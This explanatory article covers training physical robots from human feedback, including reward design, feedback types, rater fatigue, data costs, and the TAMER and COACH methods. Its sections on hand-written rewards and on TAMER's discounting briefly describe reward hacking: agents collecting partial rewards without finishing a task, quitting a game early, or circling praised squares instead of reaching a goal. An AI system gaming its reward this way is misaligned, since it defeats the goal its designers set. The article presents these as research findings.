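# Training physical robots from human feedback when feedback is slow, rare and constrained by safety

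## What does it mean to train a robot from human feedback?

Training a robot from human feedback means using people's reactions to its behaviour to improve the program that controls it. The reactions can be approval, a comparison between two attempts, a verdict of success or failure, or a correction. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Usually an engineer writes the scoring rule in advance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply either the score itself or judgements from which a second program learns to predict it. RLHF predates its well-known use in chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two 2011 papers on learning from comparisons,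 and lists work on direct human rewards from ten years before that.

For example, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper named after the model it presents, describes a robot that folds clothes at the company Physical Intelligence. The robot has two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper and a wrist camera, and a third camera between the arms. It has 200 seconds to pull a T-shirt or a pair of shorts out of a basket, flatten it, fold it and stack it in the top right corner of the table.

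### The basic terms

The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next. The policy here is a large neural network whose input includes the three camera images and the current positions of the joints and grippers. An *action* is one command to the motors that specifies an angle for each of the twelve joints and a setting for each gripper. The motors receive fifty actions a second. An *episode*, or attempt, starts with the shirt in the basket and ends when the robot succeeds, fails or runs out of time. An episode that runs the full 200 seconds contains 10,000 actions. Somebody then puts the shirt back in the basket, which roboticists call a *reset*.

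The *reward* is a number that scores a step or an attempt. Amin and colleagues use about the plainest one imaginable. Every step costs one point, except the last, which costs nothing after a success and a large fixed penalty after a failure. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, so a successful fold that takes 100 seconds earns about −5,000 and one that takes 80 seconds earns about −4,000, which is better. Training looks for the policy with the highest return on average. (Many systems also shrink rewards that lie further in the future. This one does not.)

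The average matters because the robot cannot see everything that affects the outcome. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that a robot may watch an object move without knowing its mass or friction. The same tug may therefore flatten one shirt but drag another off the table.

The *value function* is an estimate of the return still to come from a given situation. With this reward it works as a countdown: if failure is unlikely, a value of −4,000 means that the policy typically needs another 4,000 steps, or 80 seconds. The *advantage* of an action is how much better things turned out than the value function predicted. Amin and colleagues calculate it over a short run of steps:

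advantage = rewards during those steps + value afterwards − value before

Suppose the value is −4,000 and the robot spends one second (50 steps) on a sleeve. If the sleeve lands flat and the value rises to −3,700, the advantage is −50 − 3,700 + 4,000 = +250, which means the move saved five seconds. If the sleeve bunches up and the value drops to −4,500, the advantage is −550. Once a value function is reasonably accurate, it converts one result at the end of an attempt into a score for each move, so nobody has to score the moves by hand.

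### Why the reward is hard to write by hand

The points scheme relies on a person to decide whether the attempt succeeded. When Amin and colleagues measure success rates, human raters make this decision based on several aspects of quality.

Suppose an engineer wants to replace the raters with a formula for "folded neatly and gently". The robot has cameras and the positions of its own joints, but no sensor that measures neatness or gentleness. A program could check whether the outline of the cloth is a rectangle, but a rectangular fold can still have the collar on the wrong side, and in one version of the task Amin and colleagues count a fold as a success only if the collar faces up. Gentleness is even harder to check. A force sensor at the wrist would help, but somebody would still have to decide how much force is too much for silk.

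*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) says that in many real problems, defining a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. It adds that a single true reward may not exist for matters of taste. In its example of an imaginary household robot, the owner objects that shirts should not be folded at all, because they go on hangers.

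Engineers can try to help the learner with partial rewards, such as a point for each centimetre a sleeve moves towards the middle of the shirt. *Physical AI* calls such rewards dense and warns that poor design leads to unintended behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that a partial reward is given for something that usually accompanies the goal, so the learner can collect it without reaching the goal, a fault known as *reward hacking*. They cite agents that gathered intermediate rewards and never finished the task, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. Without the large penalty for failure, the shirt robot could have the same fault. If it lost a point for every step, and dropping the shirt ended the attempt with no further penalty, its best policy would be to throw the shirt on the floor at once.

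### Copying people and learning what they want

One way to avoid the problem is to train without a reward. A person controls the robot remotely (*teleoperation*) to fold shirts while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Training then makes the policy more likely to issue the commands the person issued in similar situations. This is *imitation learning*, and each recording is a *demonstration*. A demonstration contains a usable action for every moment of the task, and the robot can learn from it without trial and error.

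But the policy learns only what people did in the situations they reached. If a small slip leaves the cloth in a shape that no demonstration contains, the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the errors build up. Imitation also limits speed. As Amin and colleagues note, a policy that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and those include the hesitations of someone folding laundry through a pair of mechanical arms. The policy also needs many demonstrations. The roboticist Erdem Bıyık says that each task usually takes hundreds of high-quality ones (Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*), which is more than an ordinary household will ever provide.

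In reward learning, people judge the robot's own attempts, and a *reward model*, usually another neural network, learns to predict their judgements. The policy then learns to earn high scores from the reward model, including on attempts that nobody has judged. A person only has to recognise a good fold, which is much easier than producing one by remote control, so the robot can in principle become faster or neater than anyone who taught it. Another advantage of judgements, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, is that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

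Judgements also have weaknesses. Each one carries little information, and Bıyık warns that a robot may need many more rounds of interaction than demonstrations. People can only judge what the robot already does, so if every attempt leaves the shirt in a heap, they can only compare failed attempts. The reward model will also contain mistakes, some of them copied from the people who trained it, and a policy can learn to exploit those mistakes.

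Inverse reinforcement learning is a hybrid method that is meant to infer the reward from demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues are skeptical of it because demonstrations generally don't determine a unique reward, and the resulting policy has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator. Real robots are more commonly trained on demonstrations first, until the policy sometimes succeeds at a task such as folding a shirt, and then on feedback about its own attempts.

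### Five kinds of human signal

Feedback comes in more forms than the thumbs up or down of a chatbot. Five of them matter for robots.

| Signal | What the person does | When | How much the learner gets from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live approval | Presses a button for "good" or "bad" while the robot folds | During the attempt, moments after the movement | Little per press, but each press points to a particular moment |
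| Comparison of recordings | Watches two clips and picks the better one | Afterwards, at any convenient time | One choice per pair of clips, with no hint of which moment decided it |
| Success label | Marks the attempt as a success or a failure | Once, at the end | One yes or no for as many as 10,000 actions |
| Correction | Takes the controls or pushes the arm, and shows a better movement | During the attempt, when something goes wrong | The most per event: better actions, and a sign that the earlier ones were leading to trouble |
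| Involuntary signal | Just watches, while equipment records brain activity, gaze or facial expression | Throughout the attempt | A steady but noisy stream that another model must first translate into "good" or "bad" |

The last column is based largely on how many different answers a person could have given. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information. A score from 1 to 10, the rating scale used in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), carries at most a little over three bits. Someone who corrects a movement picks one path for the arm out of a practically unlimited number. Under that paper's definition, the corrected movement has to be better than the original, so a correction also includes a comparison.

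The timing of feedback (the "when" column) matters just as much on a physical robot. Live approval, which the 2009 method TAMER learns from, requires a person to watch the robot for as long as it moves. Comparisons let the person judge later, and a statistical formula converts their choices into rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this freedom so important that their survey covers only methods in which the robot does not wait for the person and the person need not be there continuously.

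A person can correct a robot by taking the controls or by pushing its arm, and a learner can treat the push as evidence about the reward that the person has in mind. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the option of moving things in the scene instead of the robot; for the laundry robot, that would mean straightening the shirt. Metz, Lindner and colleagues observe that when a person could have stepped in and did not, the learner may treat the lack of intervention as agreement. This inference is risky if the person was not watching the robot.

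Involuntary signals appeal to researchers because all other kinds of feedback take effort to give. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes button presses, annotations and comparisons as mentally demanding and disruptive to the natural flow of interaction. One involuntary signal is the *error potential*, a change in the brain's electrical activity when someone notices a mistake. Using it saves the person the effort of pressing a button, but the learner gets a less certain signal.

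### Fresh data, old data and rare rewards

Experience on a real robot is slow to collect, and learning methods differ in how long they can reuse it. *On-policy* learning uses only attempts made by the current policy. After each update, the earlier recordings can't be used because they show what a different policy did, so the robot has to fold more shirts. This waste matters on a real robot, though it hardly matters in a simulator.

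*Off-policy* learning also uses data from other sources. For the shirt robot, these are older versions of the policy, demonstrations, and periods when a person took over. The *replay buffer* stores all this data, and training samples from it repeatedly, so a single attempt can contribute to many updates.

However, the buffer of old data contains only the consequences of actions that were tried. For an untried action, the value estimate is a guess, and if the guess is too high, training will push the policy towards that action. *Physical AI* therefore advises against letting the policy move too far from behaviour that the data supports.

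A reward is *sparse* when it arrives rarely, typically once, at the end of an episode. Amin and colleagues describe their own reward as sparse even though the robot loses a point at every step, because the points depend only on elapsed time and the final label. Sparse rewards are simple and suit almost any task, but a robot that never folds a shirt by luck never receives a success to learn from. When it does succeed, the training method still has to determine which of several thousand actions contributed to the success, a problem called *credit assignment*. The advantage calculation is one way to address this problem if the value function is accurate, but the value function has to be trained on the same rare labels.

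### Vision-language-action models

Early learned robot policies often mastered one skill on one set-up, and a new camera or object could require retraining. Most work from 2025 and 2026 starts instead from a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a large model that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. *Physical AI* describes VLAs as the dominant architecture in current robot manipulation.

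Engineers usually build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a vision-language model, already trained on huge numbers of images and texts from the web, and training it further on robot recordings until it can produce motor commands. The model learns what a collar looks like from the web data and how to grip one from the robot data. Some VLAs write each action as a string of whole numbers, as if it were text. Others add a smaller network, called an *action expert*, that generates the joint angles directly. Modern VLAs of both kinds tend to predict a short run of actions at once, which makes the motion smoother and keeps errors from accumulating at every step.

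The model that folds the shirts has a backbone of about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and an action expert of 860 million. It writes the next sub-task in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup", before it outputs any joint angles. Its initial training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and kinds of robot.

VLAs learn mainly by imitation, so they inherit its limits. *Z-1* (2026) presents reinforcement learning after the imitation stage as a direct way to overcome them, and *ROVE* (2026), which applies the idea to a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, calls this an active research direction. Starting from a trained VLA also makes human feedback much more useful, because a policy that begins with random movements gives people almost nothing to judge. A VLA that already folds some shirts properly produces successes to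 label and mistakes specific enough for a person to correct.

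## Why can a person not rate every movement of a real robot?

A real robot makes too many movements, too quickly, for a person to rate each one. At 50 commands a second, the laundry robot issues up to 10,000 commands in a 200-second attempt. If training takes 300 attempts, the total is up to 3 million.

A single command is also too small to judge. It lasts a fiftieth of a second, in which a gripper moving at half a metre a second travels one centimetre. A person could instead rate all the commands a robot carries out between one plan and the next. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language-action model that predicts 50 commands at a time. The robot carries out perhaps the first 20 before it checks its cameras and plans again, so those 20 commands are in effect one decision.

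| What the person rates | Judgements in 300 attempts | Pace needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Every command | 3,000,000 | 50 a second |
| Every run of 20 commands | 150,000 | 5 every two seconds |
| Every second of movement | 60,000 | 1 a second |
| Every attempt | 300 | 1 every 200 seconds |

A live rater could probably make at most one judgement a second. That would still mean 60,000 judgements over nearly 17 hours of watching, not counting the pauses between attempts.

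Live judgements also arrive late, because a person has to see a mistake, recognise it and press a button. If that takes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the judgement arrives 10 to 40 commands after the movement it refers to. Suppose the robot bunches up a sleeve and immediately starts to pull it flat again. The person presses "bad" for the bunching, but the press arrives during the repair, and a learner that ignores the delay will be trained not to repair sleeves. TAMER allows for the delay by spreading each press over several recent moments. The delay matters more when movements are fast. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a robot learns to plug in an Ethernet cable, and half of its attempts after training take 66 commands or fewer, about 1.3 seconds. If a judgement on the first movement of a 66-command attempt arrives 40 commands late, the attempt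 is already 60% over.

A person can pause a recording, which removes the time pressure, but rating it still takes longer than watching it. In *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 12 annotators worked through 100 recorded robot attempts. Scoring progress with numbers took them 2.6 minutes per minute of video. At that pace, the 1,000 minutes of video from 300 shirt attempts would take about 43 hours. Marking only where each subtask ended and where the robot fumbled or lost progress took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, so the same 1,000 minutes would take 25 hours. Reviewers accepted 90% of these simpler annotations without revision, compared with 76% of the numerical scores, but they checked only whether annotators had followed the instructions, not whether the scores were right.

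### The slow loop around the robot

Even with a tireless rater, collecting data on a real robot would be slow. Physical Intelligence's Ethernet training took two hours and produced 15 minutes of robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest. Xu and colleagues, who describe the same work in more detail, report 5 minutes of data after about 40 minutes, also one eighth of the time. Their training runs lasted between 400 and 1,000 attempts. If the Ethernet run had 400, the average attempt took a little over two seconds and required nearly sixteen seconds of overhead.

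Longer tasks lose a smaller share of the time to resets. If each attempt at a shirt took 200 seconds and each reset took 30, the robot would spend 87% of its time collecting data. But it would make fewer than 16 attempts an hour, so 300 attempts would take over 19 hours.

Engineers can do little to speed this up. A faster computer doesn't make cloth fall or slide any faster. Resets can be fiddly. To practise the hardest part of fastening a zip tie, for example, the robot had to start each attempt already holding both ends of the tie. Every attempt also wears the hardware, and a failed one can break something. A laboratory could run more attempts at once, but each extra one would need its own robot, cameras and laundry.

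The person also can't leave while the robot practises. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, someone had to label each attempt as a success or a failure, decide when the practised part of the task began, and take over if the robot got stuck.

Most of these difficulties disappear in a simulator, where a reset takes one line of code and nothing wears out. *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), which turns a video of a person into simulated robot demonstrations, reports that teleoperation takes about 48 seconds of human time per demonstration, including resets. A simulated demonstration takes 3.6 seconds on one graphics processor, so two hours yields 2,000 simulated demonstrations or 150 real ones. *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) found a smaller gap, roughly fivefold, but with only one process running. Simulations need no operator, so a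 laboratory can widen the gap by renting more processors.

Language models have the same advantage because each attempt is a piece of text, many copies of the model can write at once, and a bad answer leaves nothing to clean up.

### Why on-policy training needs too many attempts

Cheap attempts made on-policy methods popular. The best known is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works in rounds:

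1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts.
2. The algorithm calculates the advantage of each action in the batch.
3. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely, within a limit.
4. It throws the batch away, and the new policy makes another.

The limit concerns the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the policy that made the attempt. For each action, PPO tries to maximise

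min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

where the clipped ratio has to stay within a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, pushing it further earns nothing. The limit keeps training stable, but it also means that each batch buys only a small improvement.

If a batch consists of 50 shirts, one round takes nearly three hours of movement plus 50 resets, and 300 attempts are enough for six rounds. PPO commonly needs hundreds of rounds or more. In a simulator, 50 copies of the robot could finish the batch in the time of a single attempt.

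*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) notes that PPO has worked well in simulation and for language models but calls it "too sample inefficient" for learning on real robots. Amin and colleagues add that many modern robot policies use flow matching, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise and does not readily give the probability of that action. Without that probability, the ratio used in PPO is hard to calculate.

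Both groups propose alternatives to PPO, so they have a reason to stress its faults. Amin and colleagues themselves cite two counterexamples, projects that trained vision-language-action models on real robots with on-policy methods. One used PPO and the other used a related algorithm called REINFORCE. The tasks were fairly simple, such as moving a bowl, unfolding a mat and pushing objects around a table. On-policy training on hardware is therefore possible, but it takes a lot of robot time, and longer tasks take more.

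Physical Intelligence's Ethernet robot used an off-policy method instead, which trained two small networks from stored experience at hundreds of updates a second.

### Tired and inconsistent raters

If a laboratory accepted the 17 hours of watching, the judgements would probably get worse long before the end. Most measurements of this decline come from other watching and labelling tasks, not from rating robots.

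Psychologists have studied the problem since the 1940s, when Mackworth had people monitor a simulated radar display for rare signals. Their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, rank this decline over time among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. Its cause is less certain. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, explain that watchers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals or more reluctant to report a signal. Either would hurt a robot's training. For example, a reluctant rater presses "bad" less often, which a learning algorithm could easily treat as improvement.

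Rating may even get harder as the robot improves. As *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* explains, automation turns people from active controllers into passive supervisors of machines that rarely fail, and they become worse at predicting what the machine will do. Someone who has just watched a robot make forty good folds is less likely to notice when the next one goes wrong.

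People also tire when they label at their own pace. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 small images. Their accuracy averaged 94.9%, but one worker was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers picked these two workers because their accuracy drifted, so they show that drift can happen, not how common it is. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), two of three people labelling texts gave the same answer several times in a row more often in later batches, and agreement between annotators also fell most steeply in those batches.

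Robotics researchers already account for raters' fatigue. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded successful robot attempts as high, medium or low quality. They spread the sessions over 15 days and labelled at most 160 attempts in one sitting.

Even an alert person does not apply a fixed standard. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), online workers trained a virtual dog that behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two episodes, then rated the start of a final episode. People whose dog had behaved badly tended to give positive feedback, and the others tended to give negative feedback. They were apparently rating whether the dog had improved. This is a sensible way to teach, but it gives contradictory data to a learner that treats each rating as an absolute score.

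*A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that people give less feedback as training goes on, and less of it is positive. They may be tired, or they may have stopped praising behavior they now expect. Boredom also contributes when the machine asks too many questions. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz in which a learning system kept asking its human teachers questions, and some of them reported that they would "turn their brain off".

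### What an hour of robot data costs

The best recent accounts of how much human time robot data takes cover teleoperated demonstrations, which occupy a person for the whole recording. In *Zetta-RSR* (2026), two operators each worked four eight-hour days to record 600 demonstrations. Their 64 hours of work produced 24 hours of data, so each hour of data took 2 hours and 40 minutes of work, including preparation, resets and breaks.

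*PyRUA-DataFarm* (2026) estimates that the labour for one usable hour of recordings in North America costs about $290, with a range of $190 to $520. This assumes that the operator earns $40 an hour, a quarter of the recordings are thrown away, and supervision and quality checks add 45% to the operator's cost. The estimate excludes the cost of the robot and the room. For China, the researchers got a quote of about $117 an hour with everything included.

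The American figure deserves some caution because the researchers calculated it with the help of an AI model from a web survey and their own records, and were presenting a cheaper substitute for teleoperation. The times in their records are more reliable. An operator spent 36 to 65 seconds on each demonstration and got 11 to 28 seconds of data. More complicated set-ups take longer. In *Duet* (2026), where two robots work together, each successful demonstration took 228 seconds on average.

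Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, points out in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that language models could learn from huge collections of existing text, but no comparable stock of robot recordings exists, so somebody has to make them. As he understands it, only a fraction of the data collected by teleoperation turns out to be useful for training.

Human judgements are also expensive to collect. Torne and colleagues asked people to compare two videos of a robot folding shorts on up to ten points, such as wrinkles and speed. For a fair test, they wanted the same number of ordinary comparisons, which give one answer per pair of videos. They stopped at 1,336 because matching the number would have been "prohibitively costly".

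### Where live rating works

The number of ratings needed depends on how often the robot makes a decision that a person can see. For example, a robot might choose a garment from a pile every ten seconds and leave the movement to a fixed program. A 200-second attempt would then contain 20 choices, and 300 attempts would contain 6,000. A rating that came 0.8 seconds late would still fall within the right choice. One person could rate all 6,000 choices, though not in one day.

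Researchers can also slow the task down. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people could press a key to slow a simulated game enough to give correct feedback. When they handed over to the computer, it repeated their last feedback. Other systems pause at every step until the person responds. A simulation can pause while a pole is falling, and a robot arm can often stop between movements, but stopping the arm doesn't stop a shirt that is already sliding off the table.

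Buying more robots shortens the time needed for the movements but does less to reduce the human work. In *Zetta-RSR*, one operator supervised four robots, and 600 attempts took between six and eight and a half hours. Ten laundry robots could get through the movement for 300 attempts in under two hours instead of nearly 17. Rating every second would still take 60,000 judgements, and ten people would have to watch at once. With one label per attempt, a single person would have to give a verdict every 20 seconds, which is feasible if somebody else puts the shirts back in the baskets.

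## How does TAMER learn from live approval, and how far has it got on robots?

TAMER is a method for training a machine in which a person watches it and presses one button for "good" and another for "bad". The name stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, where "agent" means any program that chooses actions. Knox and Stone (2008) introduced the method in *TAMER* using the video game Tetris, where the program places one piece at a time and the person has time to react to each. Robots usually make decisions much faster, so Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, added a way to estimate which of several recent actions a press refers to.

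### From a button press to a movement

TAMER repeats these steps for as long as the person keeps training:

1. The robot carries out an action, and the computer records it together with the situation, or *state*, in which the robot chose it.
2. The person presses plus (+1) or minus (−1), or does nothing. Several quick presses add up to a stronger signal.
3. The program divides the value of each press among the actions it may refer to.
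4. A regression method, which fits a function to examples, updates R_H(s, a), a prediction of the reward the person would give for action a in state s.
5. In the next state, the program calculates this prediction for every available action and picks the action with the highest one.

R_H is a reward model, but Knox and Stone's program chooses actions directly from it, without a value function or separate policy network. When the person presses nothing, the program leaves the model unchanged, because the person may have looked away or already be satisfied.

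They also found that the program did not need to try random actions in their games. If the person keeps pressing minus for an action, its predicted reward falls below that of another action, which the program then tries. Avoiding random actions is attractive on a physical robot, where random movements can break things.

To divide up a press, the designer first chooses a probability distribution for human reaction times. An action's share of the press is the probability that the person was reacting to that action. Suppose the person presses plus at 10.0 seconds, and the designer assumes that reactions take between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, with every delay in that range equally likely. The press then refers to something that happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. If the robot switched from turning to driving forward at 9.5 seconds, the shares are

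turning: (9.5 − 9.2) / 0.6 = 0.5

driving forward: (9.8 − 9.5) / 0.6 = 0.5

In the version of TAMER that later ran on a robot, this press adds 0.5 to the reward recorded for each action. If the switch had come at 9.7 seconds, turning would have received five sixths of the credit. A person who meant to praise only the turn has also praised driving forward, but later presses can correct this because the robot will take both actions again. For the laundry robot, the same window would contain 30 commands, and each would get a thirtieth of the credit.

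Knox and Stone tested TAMER on two simulated tasks, one of which was Tetris. Nine people trained Tetris programs, which cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game. Competing methods that learned without a person had cleared at most five lines by then, though the best of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the program. Live approval therefore led to faster early learning but much lower final scores. That trade-off suits robots better than games, because a robot can't easily practise thousands of times.

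The other task was to get a simulated car out of a valley by rocking it back and forth. The car made a decision about every 150 milliseconds, too often for anyone to rate each one, so this task tested the credit-spreading method. Nineteen people trained the car. Over 20 attempts, their cars spent less total time in the valley, on average, than cars trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

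### Why TAMER ignores the future

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards. It usually multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1, and engineers rarely set it below 0.9. TAMER sets γ to 0, so only the predicted reward for the next action counts.

Knox and Stone argue that the program doesn't need to add up later judgements, because a person's judgement of an action already includes its consequences. A person who sees the robot grip a shirt in the right place can press plus at once, because it is already clear that the grip will help. An engineer's reward for a finished fold arrives long after the movements that made it possible. Credit assignment is also much easier with live approval, since a press can only refer to the last second or so.

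Adding up future praise also causes a practical problem. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), people trained a simulated robot to reach a goal on a grid of 30 squares. People tend to praise more than they scold, so a program that does this can collect more praise by circling through praised squares than by reaching the goal, which ends the attempt and the praise. Feedback from 86.6% of the trainers created such a loop, and performance fell sharply as γ, the weight on future reward, approached 1.

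Because TAMER ignores the future, the trainer has to "micromanage" the robot, as Knox and Stone put it. R_H captures which action to take in each state but not the goal of those actions. Someone training the laundry robot would have to approve the right movements for a crumpled shirt and then again for a shirt with one sleeve tucked under. Praise for a finished fold would not teach the robot how to make one. If a lamp blocked the arm's usual path, the robot could not work out another, because it would not have learned the goal.

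Knox and Stone partly solved the problem by changing the grid task so that reaching the goal sent the robot back to the start without ending the stream of rewards. Training then worked even at γ = 0.99, and further tests suggested that the trainers had conveyed where the goal was as well as how to get there. However, the program recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, and a robot that sees through cameras has far too many states for that. When the researchers concentrated the updates on squares near the robot, as many reinforcement learning algorithms do, the trainers' generous praise caused problems again.

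### Nexi, the first robot trained with TAMER

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) described the first use of TAMER on a physical robot. Knox taught Nexi, a wheeled robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to move in relation to an object that he carried around the room. Infrared cameras tracked the robot and the object.

The researchers kept the problem small. The state was just the distance and direction to the object, and Nexi had four actions: turn left, turn right, drive forward and stay still. Turns lasted 2.5 seconds and the other actions 1.5 seconds. At the intended speeds, one step moved the robot about 11 centimetres forward or turned it about 21 degrees. Because the steps were this long, most presses applied to a single step, and the researchers used the 0.2-to-0.8-second window to match the rest to steps.

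To predict the reward for an action, the program looked up the most similar past situations in which Nexi had taken that action and averaged their recorded rewards. The number it averaged was the square root of the number of past situations recorded for that action, rounded down, so a single mistaken press mattered less as training went on. The program also shrank the rewards from less similar situations towards zero, so that a few early negative rewards could not make the robot avoid an action everywhere.

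Knox used a hand-held remote to teach five behaviours from scratch. The program was the same each time, and only his button presses and his handling of the object differed.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training (minutes) | Whole session (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about 60 centimetres away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
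| Look away | Turn until it faced away from the object | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object was close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Magnetic control | Move away when the object came near its back, as if the object repelled it | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Each step took 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, so the 4.7 minutes for the toy tantrum contained fewer than 200 decisions, whereas the laundry robot issues that many commands in four seconds.

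Nearly all the failed sessions failed because what the trainer saw didn't match what the program had recorded. The most common problem was that Knox carried the object out of the cameras' range without noticing. The program kept using the object's last known position, so Nexi responded to that position while Knox judged the response against the real one. The researchers added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object. Another problem was that the robot needed time to accelerate after each change of action, so a press could be counted toward the wrong step. The researchers made the steps long enough for a person to see which action the robot was carrying out.

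Both problems come from having a physical body and generally don't occur in simulation. Knox and colleagues compare them to an experiment by Crick and colleagues in which people steered a robot by remote control. People who saw only what the robot's sensors detected drove worse than people who watched a video of the scene, but recordings of their driving were better training data. A trainer who knows more than the robot can give feedback that makes no sense given what the robot has sensed.

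The Nexi study shows that live approval alone can teach a physical robot several different behaviours. It offers much less evidence about how easy the teaching is, because the only trainer was Knox, the study's first author and one of TAMER's inventors. The training times are also hard to compare. "Go to", which he taught first, took 27.3 minutes. By the time he taught the other four, he had the alarm, a better teaching strategy and another half day of practice, any of which could explain why they took less time.

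### COACH and feedback that depends on progress

TAMER's model has a single target for each action in each state, even though trainers may change their standards. In the virtual dog experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, people seemed to rate improvement instead of applying a fixed standard. James MacGlashan and his co-authors concluded that feedback depends on the learner's current policy and proposed that it works like an advantage:

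A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the value function, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the robot takes action a now and then follows its policy.

An action's advantage changes as the robot learns, much as a sensible teacher's feedback would. Suppose, for example, that three ways of handling a sleeve have Q values of 1, 2 and 3. If the robot almost always uses the worst one, V is about 1, so the middle one has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the robot almost always uses the best one, V is about 3 and the middle one's advantage falls to about −1. The best one's advantage is then about 0, so the trainer can stop praising it.

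Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), has no model of the person's reward. It changes the policy directly after each press:

change in the policy's parameters = learning rate × feedback × ∇ log π(s, a)

The last term is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action a more likely in state s. A plus press moves the policy in that direction, and a minus press moves it the opposite way. The person thus replaces the value function. The researchers proved that the algorithm reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, if the feedback matches the advantage. The proof assumes an ideal teacher, since a real trainer can only estimate the robot's policy by watching it.

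COACH was tested on a physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, which chose between five actions every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program applied each button press to the decision six steps earlier, about 0.2 seconds before. It also gave some credit to older decisions through an *eligibility trace*, a record of recent actions that fades over time. For ordinary presses of +1 and −1, the credit halved about every 0.45 seconds. A +4 button used a trace that took almost four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a whole sequence of actions.

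One of the co-authors trained the robot in five behaviours with a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder, and each took less than two minutes, including checking. To teach the robot to drive to the cylinder, the trainer used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and rewarded the whole trip with a +4 press. Afterwards, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

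TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours on the same robot, and it tended to forget earlier lessons. To show why, the researchers taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, with many rapid plus presses, and to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but when they praised it with a single press, it drove off. Suppose TAMER predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A new reward of 1 lowers the prediction for staying, and once that falls below 3, the robot starts driving. Under COACH, a plus press always makes the praised action more likely.

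The example exposes a flaw in TAMER, but the experiment is weak evidence of how much better COACH would be in practice. COACH's inventors ran both methods, one of them was the trainer, and they reported the results as a qualitative case study. The idea behind COACH has lasted, however. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the central theoretical contribution of this line of research as recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

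### Learning from images

Nexi's program received two numbers as input, and the TurtleBot's received features hand-designed to detect the colours of the two objects. But a robot that handles clothes has to learn from images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) adapted TAMER to images by using a deep neural network for R_H. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling, not on a physical robot.

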